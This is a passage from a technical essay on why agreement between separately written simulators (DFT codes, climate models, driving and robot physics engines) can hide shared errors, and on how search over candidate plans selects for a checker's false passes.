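| The two furthest-apart all-electron codes | 1.0 |
| VASP and WIEN2k | 1.9 |
| GPAW and WIEN2k | 3.3 |
| VASP and experiment | 23.5 |

The gap between VASP and experiment is about 12 times the gap between VASP and WIEN2k. The comparison with experiment includes some materials that the PBE functional is known to describe badly, but its error is also clear in the others. Without those materials, PBE volumes were on average 3.8% larger than the measured ones, ten times the average difference between the two all-electron codes that differed most.

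Suppose a crystal has a true volume of 100 and PBE, solved exactly, gives 103.8. Two good codes might report 103.6 and 104.0. If an engineer needs a material with a volume of at least 102, both codes would wrongly pass this crystal. Their close agreement is evidence that neither has a serious coding fault, but it gives no information about the error in PBE.

### A more detailed code with the same functional

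The faster codes save time by replacing the innermost electrons of each atom, which take no direct part in bonding, with a simplified force called a *pseudopotential*. They relate to all-electron codes much as a fast model relates to a checking simulator. Running the all-electron code can expose a bad pseudopotential, but if both codes use the same functional, the check will miss errors in the functional, which is the source of most of the error.

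Disagreement between the codes was also a poor guide to where PBE would fail. In the 2014 review, VASP and GPAW differed most from WIEN2k on technetium and ruthenium, which belong to a class of metals that PBE describes fairly well. The codes were much closer on argon, where all three gave volumes within 1% of each other, although PBE greatly overestimates the volumes of noble gases. Investigating only the largest disagreements would therefore have missed the error on argon. This is partly because disagreement was measured in energy, and a small difference in volume changes the energy much more in a stiff metal than in a soft crystal like argon.

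PBE's error varies just as much between two forms of the same element. After Lejaeghere and colleagues corrected for the average bias, the remaining volume error was 2% for diamond and 39% for graphite. Graphite consists of sheets held together by weak dispersion forces, which PBE leaves out. In Littlewood and Miller's model, graphite is difficult for every PBE code, however different the teams that wrote them.

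Comparing predictions with experiment can reveal a shared error and sometimes help reduce it. Lejaeghere and colleagues used the pure elements to estimate how far PBE overstates volumes, then tested the resulting correction on 31 compounds. Without the correction, the measured volume fell outside the predicted range for seven compounds, and PBE was too high for all seven. The correction reduced that number to two and cut the average error by about half, from 0.78 to 0.40 cubic ångströms per atom. It worked because the error was nearly the same for most of these materials, and it would not have fixed a prediction for graphite.

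The codes had not always agreed. Published PBE values for the crystal spacing of silicon, a well-studied material, once varied by 0.05 ångströms, about as much as a typical value differed from experiment. In the 2016 study they agreed within 0.01 ångströms. A 1998 set of pseudopotentials for the code CASTEP had an average Δ of 6.5 from the all-electron codes, and its 2015 successor had an average of 0.7. Developers achieved some of this improvement by using Δ to adjust their pseudopotentials. This makes the codes more precise, but a code's agreement with a reference it was adjusted to match is not independent evidence that either is right.

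### An error from a shared setting

The 2016 study covered only pure elements. *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 960 crystals, using four simple crystal structures of each of the first 96 elements and six of its oxides. Many of these crystals do not exist in nature, so experiments could not have supplied the right answers, but the crystals can still be used to check whether codes solve the same equations.

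Two all-electron codes, FLEUR and WIEN2k, provided the reference values. The crystal volumes they calculated differed by less than 0.1% for 93% of the crystals and by more than 0.3% for only five. Both codes use the same numerical method to represent electrons, with differences in the details, so this agreement is a better test of the programming than of the method. Bosoni and colleagues used the average of the two codes' results to assess nine faster approaches and improve some of the pseudopotentials those approaches use.

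A comparison like this requires everybody to use the same settings, including the density of the mesh of points over which the codes add up the electrons' contributions. The chosen mesh was fine enough for nearly every crystal, since switching to a denser one in WIEN2k changed the volume by less than 0.07% for all but two. The larger exception was the rubidium oxide RbO₃, whose volume changed by 3.7%, even though FLEUR and WIEN2k had differed by only 0.34% on that crystal.

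Bosoni and colleagues suggest using the difference between the two codes to estimate the precision of their data. For RbO₃, that difference is only about a tenth of the change caused by the denser mesh. Their data still serve their main purpose, since they define the reference values for a fixed mesh and tell users to adopt the same one. But anyone who wanted the true PBE volume of RbO₃ would get the same misleading answer from two excellent codes, because both used the same mesh.

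Another setting can determine which of two very different answers a code gives. For erbium in the diamond structure, the energy curve has two minima at widely separated volumes. Which one is deeper depends on how the calculation blurs the boundary between occupied and empty electron states to help it converge. Two codes that use the same blurring will give the same minimum, and changing the blurring can make both give the other. A simulated robot whose foot is about to slip could be similarly sensitive to the time step.

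### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate models divide the atmosphere and ocean into cells and calculate how air, water and heat move between them. Processes smaller than a cell, such as individual clouds, need approximate formulas called *parametrisations*. Research groups can choose different formulas, so climate models, unlike PBE codes, do not all solve the same equations. Dozens of groups contribute results to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and reports often average these results with equal weight, as if the models were independent.

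Many of the models are related, however. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by how similarly their simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time. Models from the same institution were similar, as were models that contained versions of the same atmosphere component. A follow-up on the project's fifth phase, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013), found that most models were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some also exchanged code with others. The new models matched observations better than the old ones, and the worst of the old ones were gone. Modeling groups were presumably keeping and sharing what worked, which improves individual models but makes them less independent.

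Two accurate climate models will produce similar output even if they share no code, because both resemble the real climate. *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, 2023) therefore uses published descriptions, rather than model output, to reconstruct which models inherited code from which. The resulting family tree contains 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. It focuses almost entirely on the atmosphere, where much of the sharing occurs. The models fall into 12 main families, and those in the same family often have similar climate properties, such as how much eventual warming they predict from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

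Kuma proposes giving models less weight if they have many close relatives. The simplest way is to average within each family first. Suppose seven of ten models belong to one family and predict 5°C of warming, while the other three are unrelated and predict 3°C. The ordinary average is 4.4°C. Counting each family once gives (5 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3.5°C. The second average doesn't depend on how many copies of the family's code people submitted, but it isn't necessarily closer to the truth, since the family might be large because its code is good.

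Several models in the sixth phase of CMIP predicted much more warming than assessments based on several kinds of evidence. Kuma wrote in the 2022 draft of the study that dependence between models had become more pronounced in that phase because the same models had contributed more runs. Weighting models by ancestry partly reconciled the sixth phase with the fifth, so some of the apparent change between the two generations may have come from which model families were most heavily represented. Stanley (2023) adds in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* that researchers can extend the tree as new models appear.

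No comparable family tree seems to exist for physics engines, but making one for two simulators would take much less work than making one for 167 climate models.

### How many models is 24 models?

Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler tried to measure this dependence in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011). They compared 24 models from the third phase of CMIP with observations of the twentieth-century climate. They analyzed the models' errors so that two good models wouldn't count as dependent merely because both were right. They removed the part of the error pattern that the models had in common, then calculated how strongly each pair's remaining errors were correlated.

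One way to turn these correlations into an effective number of models uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations, which measure how much of the total variation lies along each independent pattern:

M_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_M)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_M²)

The top of the fraction is always M², where M is the actual number of models. The bottom equals the sum of the squares of every entry in the table, including each model's correlation of 1 with itself. If no two models have correlated errors, M_eff equals M, and if all have identical errors, it is 1. When every pair has the same correlation r, the formula simplifies to

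M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)r²)

Pennell and Reichler found that their 24 models were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent models, depending on the method. Such a drop does not require strong correlation, since the simplified formula gives 7.8 when r = 0.3 for every pair. Adding more models of the same kind would help very little, because M_eff could not exceed 1/r², or about 11. Pennell and Reichler also found that models from the same centre did not account for the whole reduction, so groups with no obvious connection were making similar errors too.

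The effective number of models depends on how it will be used. When the models are averaged, it measures how much their individual errors cancel and equals M/(1 + (M − 1)r), with r in place of r². At r = 0.3, averaging 24 models reduces the error only as much as averaging three independent ones would. For counting distinct error patterns, the formula with r² gives about eight models from the same correlations.

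Neither figure includes error that all the models share equally, because Pennell and Reichler removed the common part before calculating the correlations. Leaving it in would have hidden the relationships between individual models. But a collection could have a high effective number and still contain a large bias that comparing its models with each other would not reveal.

### The second rain band

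The trade winds of the two hemispheres meet near the equator in the intertropical convergence zone (ITCZ), where rising air produces a band of heavy rain. Over the central and eastern Pacific, this band lies mostly north of the equator. Many climate models produce a second band south of the equator that is much too strong and lasts for too much of the year. Climate scientists call this error the double-ITCZ bias.

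Baijun Tian and Xinyu Dong looked for the double-ITCZ bias in 75 models from three phases of CMIP, in *The Double-ITCZ Bias in CMIP3, CMIP5, and CMIP6 Models* (2020). The bias was only slightly smaller in the latest generation than in the earlier ones, and its size varied a good deal between models. Climate scientists had known about it throughout that period, which shows that even a well-known error, visible when models are compared with satellite measurements, can survive many rounds of separate development.

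Averaging many models does little to reduce a bias they share. Suppose every model overestimates rainfall in the region by 2 millimetres a day because of a common cause, and each also has an unrelated error of typically 2 millimetres. A single model's typical error is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 millimetres. The average of 25 models has a typical error of √(2² + 2²/25), or 2.04 millimetres, because averaging reduces the unrelated errors to about 0.4 millimetres but leaves the shared error unchanged.

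A natural remedy for an error that many models share is a finer grid, which can represent coasts, mountains and ocean currents more faithfully. The High Resolution Model Intercomparison Project (HighResMIP) is one of the few direct tests of whether this higher fidelity removes the error. It compares runs of the same model on a coarse grid and a fine one, changing as little else as possible.

Eduardo Moreno-Chamarro and colleagues analysed five of these models in *Impact of increased resolution on long-standing biases in HighResMIP-PRIMAVERA climate models* (2022). The finer versions had atmospheric cells about 25 to 50 kilometres wide, compared with 100 to 200 kilometres in the coarse ones, and most also had a finer ocean. On average, the finer grids weakened the second rain band in versions that simulated both atmosphere and ocean, but they made little or no difference in versions that took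 sea temperatures from observations. Another common bias, overly warm water around Antarctica, stayed the same or got worse. Moreno-Chamarro and colleagues concluded that the finer grids had not clearly reduced the biases studied, and that better physics, better tuning or still finer grids might be necessary.

The result is less surprising given how the models treat rain. A tropical storm cloud may be only a few kilometres across, so a model with cells 25 kilometres wide still needs the same kind of approximate formula for it as a coarser model. Models with cells a few kilometres wide can do without some of these formulas, so they are a different test. Similarly, in a robot simulator, a smaller time step or a more detailed mesh of the robot's foot will reduce errors caused by the time step or the mesh, but will not correct a friction law that is wrong for the floor.

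### Whether agreement confirms a result

Philosophers of science disagree about how much support a result gains when many models produce it. Agreement would make a prediction likely to be true if, for example, we had good reason to think that at least one of the models was right about it. It would also raise our confidence if the models were more likely to agree on a true prediction than on a false one. Wendy Parker argues in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) that nobody has shown that present collections of climate models meet such conditions. Groups contribute the models they already have, and no one has chosen those models to cover the range of ways climate science might be mistaken.

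Elisabeth Lloyd argues in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (2010) and later work that agreement among climate models can count as evidence. The models differ in many of their assumptions but share a causal core, which includes the warming effect of greenhouse gases. In Lloyd's view, if models with different assumptions all reproduce the observed warming, and laboratory or field evidence supports those assumptions separately, their agreement supports the core. The shared core looks like a weakness if the models are meant to provide independent evidence, but for Lloyd it is what their agreement confirms.

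The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Lloyd relies on evidence from outside the models and is mainly concerned with whether greenhouse gases cause warming. Parker asks what agreement among models adds by itself, mainly for predictions of climates that nobody has yet observed. The case for greenhouse warming can be very strong even if agreement among models about one region's rainfall next century is weak evidence for that prediction, particularly if all the models wrongly produce a second rain band nearby.

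Jonah Schupbach offers a more practical test in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). A model's result may be true, or it may have another explanation, such as a coding fault. A second model that gives the same result adds support if it would probably have given a different one had one of those other explanations been correct. On this account, the second model must be able to rule out some of the other explanations, but it does not need to be independent of the first in general.

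An invented example with crystals shows how this works. Suppose that a PBE code predicts that a new crystal is stable, and that we think there is a 70% chance that it is, a 20% chance that a fault in the code produced the prediction and a 10% chance that PBE's own error did. A second PBE code would certainly repeat the prediction in the first and last cases, but would repeat it only one time in ten if the first code had a fault. If it agrees, the probability that the crystal is stable rises to

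0.70 / (0.70 + 0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 85%

A third PBE code that agrees raises the probability to 87%, and no number of further PBE codes can raise it above 87.5%, because they would all repeat PBE's error. If the third calculation instead uses a different theory, one that would repeat PBE's error only one time in ten, its agreement raises the probability to about 98%.

The calculation depends on knowing the possible explanations and roughly how likely each is, and people are often wrong about both. It still helps in choosing a second simulator. If the main worry about a climbing plan is a bug in the planner's contact code, a separately written engine is a good check, but it isn't if the main worry is an error in a torque limit that both simulators use.

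## Driving and robot simulators compared with each other and with reality

Driving and robot simulators produce the kind of pass-or-fail result a planner needs, such as whether a car stays in its lane or a robot falls. Researchers have run the same controllers and scenarios in two or three of these simulators, and some have also tested them on the real machine. Most of these comparisons measure how often the simulators agree, which is much easier to measure than how often they are wrong together.

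### One pedestrian detector in two driving simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested one pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In each scenario, a car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position to bring the two as close together as possible. Forty searches in each simulator produced 400 scenarios, all of them collisions or near misses. A scenario counted as unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues then ran each simulator's 400 scenarios in the other simulator.

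| Search ran in | Verdict there | Unsafe in the other simulator | Safe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 unsafe | 78 | 151 |
| PreScan | 171 safe | 38 | 133 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 unsafe | 212 | 24 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 164 safe | 0 | 164 |

The simulators agreed on 94% of the scenarios found by searching in Pro-SiVIC but on only 53% of those found by searching in PreScan. In the PreScan set, one simulator's rating did little to predict the other's. Pro-SiVIC rated as unsafe 34% of the scenarios that PreScan rated unsafe and 22% of those that PreScan rated safe. The same two simulators can therefore look closely related or almost independent, depending on which one was used for the search.

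The contrast was in whether the system detected the pedestrian. The scenarios found in PreScan included 83 near misses in which the system detected the pedestrian in one simulator and missed them in the other, while those found in Pro-SiVIC included none. The cause could be the simulated sensors, the pedestrian's movement or the warning system itself. Small differences in motion do not explain the contrast, because they stopped about 31% of the scenarios from being near misses whichever simulator the scenarios were found in.

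It matters which simulator does the checking, as it did with programs 7 and 12 in Knight and Leveson's data. A check in Pro-SiVIC would have rejected 38 of the 171 scenarios that were safe in PreScan, but a check in PreScan would have rejected none of the 164 that were safe in Pro-SiVIC. Either all 164 verdicts were correct or PreScan caught none of the wrong ones. Nobody tested the scenarios with a real car, so we don't know which.

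Borg and colleagues also looked for the conditions that made scenarios unsafe. In PreScan the main condition was the car's speed, and in Pro-SiVIC it was the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only condition common to both was a car speed of 72 km/h or more, at which the detector tends to fail. They had already removed buildings and shadows from the scene to make the two simulators as alike as they could.

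### Digital siblings

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tried to use such disagreements. They tested neural networks that steer a car along a lane in two general-purpose simulators, which they call *digital siblings*. BeamNG models the car as a deformable body and Udacity models it as a rigid one. They aimed to predict failures in a third simulator, Donkey, which models a real one-sixteenth-scale car.

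Biagiola and colleagues used a search to generate winding roads in each of two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, then tested the car on every road in both. They grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpest curve. For each group, they calculated how often the car left its lane in each simulator and multiplied the two rates. If the car leaves the lane on 80% of a group's roads in BeamNG and 50% in Udacity, the group scores 40%. If it never leaves the lane in BeamNG, the score is zero, whatever happens in Udacity.

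This uses the multiplication argument again, but here the product only has to rank groups of roads. In four of six cases (three networks, each trained on two kinds of image), the product correlated with the failure rate in Donkey better than either BeamNG or Udacity did alone. The gain was small, with an average correlation across the six cases of 0.55 for the product, 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity. The main benefit was that users didn't have to choose one simulator and risk picking the worse one, which they could not have identified without access to Donkey.

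The siblings helped most where they erred in opposite directions. One network's steering errors were too small in BeamNG and too large in Udacity, so the pooled errors were closer to those on Donkey than either simulator's were alone. Pooling two simulators that both made the errors too small would not have helped in this way.

Multiplying is the wrong rule for a planner because it cancels any failure that appears in only one simulator. This saves test engineers from chasing false alarms, but a planner's user wants to be warned when a plan fails only in the checking simulator.

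Donkey's match to the real car is also less certain than the term "digital twin" suggests. Biagiola and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the networks' steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in Donkey and on the real car. But two drives can have the same distribution of steering angles and still leave the road in different places.

BeamNG correlated better with Donkey than Udacity did in five of the six cases, even though Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine. A common engine can make two simulators fail on the same roads, but differences between the simulated cars can evidently matter more.

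### Searching in two simulators at once

Each search in the digital-siblings method uses one simulator, so it can spend much of its time on roads that are difficult only in that simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes MultiSim, which runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search. It favours roads that differ from those already driven and on which the car strays far from the centre of the lane in both simulators, by a similar distance in each. The car fails if it strays by more than 2.2 metres.

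Sorokin and colleagues had three simulators: BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. They called a failure valid if it recurred in whatever simulators the search had not used, in all five repeat runs. These are the averages over three steering networks:

| Method | Simulators in which the failure was found | Further simulators that had to confirm it | Valid failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSim | 2 | 1 | 70% |
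| Separate searches, merged afterwards | 2 | 1 | 65% |
| Search in one simulator | 1 | 2 | 47% |

The 47% figure is not directly comparable with the other two because the failures behind it had to recur in two further simulators instead of one. If each further simulator confirmed 69% of the failures it received, two in a row would confirm 0.69², or about 47%, so the extra test could account for almost the whole gap between 47% and 70%. The merged searches are a fairer comparison, and MultiSim's advantage over them is five percentage points.

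The rates behind the averages also varied widely between networks. When the search used BeamNG and Donkey, Udacity confirmed 99% of the failures for the first network, 98% for the second and about 25% for the third. When it used BeamNG and Udacity, Donkey confirmed 55% for the first network and 80% for the third.

The 99% may reflect the limited steering of the car in Udacity rather than close agreement between the simulators. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that this car could not steer as sharply as the others. A car like that will leave its lane on many difficult roads, so nearly any failure found on such a road in another simulator would also occur in Udacity. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how often the car fails in Udacity on equally winding roads that it completes in BeamNG and Donkey.

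The study counts a failure as valid if all three simulators agree on it. It did not use a real car. If all three simulators gave the tyres too little grip, the car would leave its lane in each one and the failure would count as valid, even though a real car would have stayed in its lane. The method can remove errors peculiar to one simulator but cannot detect an error that all three share.

MultiSim also starts with failures and removes false alarms about the driving system, whereas a planner needs to know how often the car would fail in reality on a road it completes in both simulators. The validation step re-ran only failures, so the 70% figure does not measure how often a second simulator would expose a bad plan.

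Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which roads would give different results in different simulators. These roads lay mostly on the boundary between those the car completed and those it did not. MultiSim skips such roads to save time, but someone checking a plan could instead treat a predicted difference between simulators as a sign that the plan has little margin for error.

The choice of simulator can affect which driving system looks best. *PCLA-Bridge* (2026) runs driving agents trained in the CARLA simulator in other engines, and no agent came first in all of them. Comparisons that include a real vehicle are rarer. Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a small car in software, in two setups that mix real and simulated parts, and in fully real driving. Such a test can show where one simulation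 of the car differs from reality, but not whether another simulator would differ from it in the same place.

### Real impacts in three physics engines

Robot simulators are easier to compare with measured motion than driving simulators, because throwing a cube onto a table is cheaper and safer than crashing a car. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) used recordings of 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube. They gave the physics engines Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet the cube's measured size, mass and starting motion, and tuned each engine's friction, stiffness and damping to reproduce the tosses as closely as possible.

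| Engine | Average position error (share of cube width) | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |

Tilting the surface gave a measured friction of 0.18, but each engine did best with a different value. The friction setting presumably compensates for other approximations in the engine. Entering the same measured friction in two simulators therefore does not guarantee that a foot will slip at the same moment in both.

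All three engines predicted some tosses badly. Acosta and colleagues found no property that cleanly separated these tosses from the rest, but many involved an edge or corner of the cube striking the table with friction. Eckhardt and Lee's model would lead us to expect some inputs like these, which are difficult for every contact routine. Drake and Bullet also made the cube bounce too little, although they calculate contact quite differently, Drake with stiff springs and Bullet with rigid constraints. Occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and came to rest on the wrong face. Shorter time steps did not improve any engine's predictions, so the errors came from the contact models or their settings rather than from coarse time-stepping.

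Acosta and colleagues then compared Drake and MuJoCo on 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, over the 50 milliseconds around each landing. Both engines reproduced the main movement of the hips, knees and ankles well, but their errors were unusually large when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, because the simulated body twisted more sharply than the real one. A real foot touches the ground over an area, which lets it resist twisting. Both engines modeled the contact as separate points, none of which can resist twisting by itself.

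Different teams wrote the two engines and used different equations for contact, but both engines still made errors on the same landings because they shared a simplification. It makes both simulators too pessimistic about ordinary jumps, but it could also cause both to wrongly pass a plan that needs the robot to pivot on its heels. The study does not count the trials on which the engines failed together, so we cannot calculate a rate to compare with those from the software experiments.

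### Approximations common to separately written engines

*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compares physics engines against three laws of contact. The Signorini condition is that solid bodies cannot overlap, can only push each other apart, and exert a force only where they touch. Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together. The maximum dissipation principle is that friction removes as much energy from sliding as that limit allows. Engines relax at least one of these laws because satisfying all three is slow. The study found that some common approximations make simulated motion much less realistic.

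The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) groups Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART as engines that keep the Signorini condition but simplify friction. In Coulomb's law, the maximum friction is the same in every direction, so the limit forms a circle when plotted. These engines replace the circle with a polygon, which makes friction too strong or too weak in some directions.

Suppose a robot's foot presses on the floor with 100 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.5. The real floor can resist a sideways push of up to 50 newtons from any direction. If an engine applies the 50-newton limit separately along two perpendicular axes, the simulated floor can resist √(50² + 50²), or about 71 newtons, along the diagonal. A diagonal push of 60 newtons would move the real foot but not the simulated one. Another engine with the same simplification would give the same false pass if its axes pointed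 the same way.

MuJoCo is outside this family. It softens contacts, and Acosta and colleagues cite reports of simulated objects that glide without quite touching or creep when they should stick. Moving a plan from PhysX to MuJoCo therefore replaces one approximation with a different one, which tests friction better than moving it from PhysX to Bullet. Chen and colleagues trained in a PhysX simulator and returned to the PhysX family for their final simulated run, in Webots, which uses a version of ODE. That run still had a separate purpose, since it used the robot model and software interface intended for the real machine.

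No simulator is the most accurate for every task. *GAUGE* (2026) compared three simulators with measured motion in 22 kinds of task. Isaac Sim did well on several tasks with rigid objects, Genesis was better on moving cloth and most soft bodies, and Newton was best in a few cases of deformation. A simulator that works well for checking a walking plan may therefore be a poor choice for checking a plan to fold a towel.

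*Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) replayed recordings of a real robot in two engines, PhysX and a version of Newton that uses MuJoCo's method. When the robot moved a kettle, calibration reduced the error from 39 to 26 millimetres in PhysX and from 41 to 25 in Newton. The similar errors might come from something outside both engines, such as the measured starting position. But errors of similar size can also point in opposite directions, and comparing the two simulated paths would then reveal them.

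### A second engine before the hardware

Training in one engine and testing in another, as Gu and colleagues did, is now common. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) calls this established practice and uses it before running a controller on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The test in the second engine can expose ordinary software mistakes as well as unrealistic physics. In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), the test uses the same observation and control code as the real robot. If that code lists the joints in the wrong order, for example, the simulated robot will probably fall, so the mistake can be found before the real robot runs the code.

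A second simulator can be a very effective check if it has different weaknesses. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained controllers for a four-legged robot inside neural networks that had learned its motion from recordings. At most one simulated episode in 512 ended in a fall. When the same controllers ran in a physics simulator, the robot fell in all 80 episodes. The 10,000 recorded time steps included no falls, so the networks had not learned to simulate one. The physics simulator calculates falls from the laws of motion, so it did not need recorded examples.

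Some researchers use the second engine in place of a robot. *Achieving Stable High-Speed Locomotion for Humanoid Robots with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports work done without access to a physical humanoid. It treats the gap between a simpler simulator and a detailed one as analogous to the gap between simulation and reality. The simulated robot ran at 4 metres per second in MuJoCo without falling. The analogy is reasonable for effects that only the detailed simulator includes, but not for effects missing from both, such as a motor weakening as it heats up.

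A second simulator deserves more trust if somebody has compared it with the robot. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), the developers had already checked their MuJoCo model extensively against the hardware. They let controllers learn freely in a different simulator, IsaacLab, and then trained a new controller in MuJoCo to imitate the result. The new controller worked on the robot without further training. Their confidence in MuJoCo rested on measurements of the robot, so it didn't depend on whether different people had written the two simulators.

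A second engine also becomes a weaker test as developers respond to its results. Chen and colleagues suggest using failures in MuJoCo and Webots to revise the training settings and then retraining. This is a sensible way to improve a controller, but after several rounds the developers have in effect selected it for passing in those simulators too.

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use several simulators during training instead of afterwards. They trained humanoid controllers in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at once, then tested them in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. The success rate was 52.8% higher than after training in Isaac Sim alone, and the controllers also ran on a real G1 humanoid robot.

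Lei and colleagues offer a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller gap from reality than any one of them. It assumes that some blend of the simulators is closer to reality than the best single one. Suppose two simulators behave as if the floor's friction were 0.4 and 0.8. If the real value is 0.6, a blend can match it, but if the real value is 0.2, every blend is worse than the simulator at 0.4 alone. The assumption therefore fails when the simulators err in the same direction. The training system has some obvious sources of such errors, since it gives every simulator the same friction, motor and robot settings as far as possible, and two of its three simulators use PhysX.

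### Agreement with the real robot

Studies that do compare simulated and real outcomes mostly report success rates and how strongly they correlate. A high correlation means that controllers that do better in simulation also tend to do better on the robot, but a particular run that passes in simulation could still fail in reality. In *SimFoundry* (2026), three controllers stacked dishes successfully in 100%, 100% and 40% of real trials, but in only 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones. The correlation was still 0.88. *DREAM* (2026) found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, although simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. Each correlation came from only three controllers.

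Correlations can also fall sharply when the task or the measure changes. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 for general tasks but 0.74 once the researchers included three that required precision. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared twelve matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs of each. Simulated and real task success correlated at 0.91, but the rates of safety violations correlated at only 0.09. The simulator reproduced some of the dangerous behaviour seen in reality, such as knocking over an object while opening a drawer, but did not predict how often it would happen.

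Researchers can find false passes only by matching individual trials. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) did this for a small robot arm and found 57 pairs in which the arm succeeded in simulation but failed in reality, and 10 in which the reverse happened. One known cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily push it out of place. Another was that the developers had shrunk many of the larger simulated objects to 70–90% of their real size. A second physics engine would probably have repeated many of these false passes if it had used the same heavy bin and small objects.

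To measure shared false passes directly, researchers would have to run the same trials in two simulators and on the robot. Two studies come close, but they report success rates or correlations for each simulator separately. *SimFoundry* also ran its controllers in a simulator called PolaRiS, where most of them did badly. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared its own simulator and IsaacLab with real trials. IsaacLab's correlation with real success was 0.65 for pushing a block but only 0.24 for routing a rope.

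As with pairs of programs, two simulators' separate error rates don't show how often both were wrong on the same trial. No study published by late 2026 appears to give the number of trials that both simulators passed and the robot failed. For the small robot arm, researchers could get much of this information by replaying the 57 known false passes in another engine, once with the original bin and objects and once with corrected ones.

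## What a pass is worth when the plan was found by search

How often a checking simulator rejects unsafe plans depends on which unsafe plans reach it, and a planner sends it only those that scored well in the fast model. The figure that matters is therefore the simulator's false-pass rate on the unsafe plans that the search returns:

c = Σ w(x) θ(x)

Here θ(x) is the probability that the checking simulator gives a false pass to the unsafe plan x, and w(x) is the fraction of returned unsafe plans that are x. Testing the simulator on random unsafe plans measures the same sum with different weights. In the earlier example, c was 10% for slipping plans and 50% for plans that overloaded the knees.

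### Why a search finds a model's errors

A plan's score in the fast model is its real quality plus an error. Choosing the plan with the highest score therefore favours both good plans and plans that the model overrates. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the result *simulation optimization bias* and show that it arises even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose two plans are each really worth 10, and the model scores each of them 9 or 11 at random. At least one plan scores 11 three times out of four, so the chosen plan scores 10.5 on average.

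The bias grows with the number of candidates. Suppose, as an invented example, that every candidate is unsafe and a simulator passes one only if it overrates it by more than two units. Each simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The search returns the candidate with the highest score in the fast model. The last three columns of the table give the chance that the checking simulator also passes that candidate, depending on how strongly the two simulators' errors correlate.

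| Candidates searched | Fast model's average error on the winner | No correlation | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3% | 10% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3% | 14% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3% | 19% | 47% |

The percentages treat the winner's error as equal to its average. Each increase in the number of candidates searched makes a false pass more likely when the simulators' errors are correlated. If the errors are unrelated, even searching a hundred times as many candidates does not weaken the check, because the search picks the winner without regard to the checking simulator's errors.

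*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a more general limit. If a search picks the best of K candidates, it overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v measures the spread of the errors in the score, apart from any constant error that affects all candidates equally. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises this limit by only 41%. But the limit assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are on a bell curve, and simulators can break that assumption. The contact error that threw a can out of a basket at 22 metres per second was far outside the range of everyday inaccuracies.

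Errors of that kind are dangerous because a search can find them even when ordinary testing misses them. Suppose one plan in 10,000 triggers a fault that gives it a very high score. A hundred random tests have a 1% chance of including such a plan. A search over 10,000 random candidates has a 63% chance of including one, and if it does, the search will return a plan that triggers the fault.

A team that keeps submitting plans until one passes is also selecting for errors in the checking simulator, just as developers do when they retrain a controller until it passes. This does little harm when most plans are safe. But suppose the box is too high for the robot, so every plan for climbing it is unsafe, and each plan independently has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the check. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 64%.

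### An illustrative calculation

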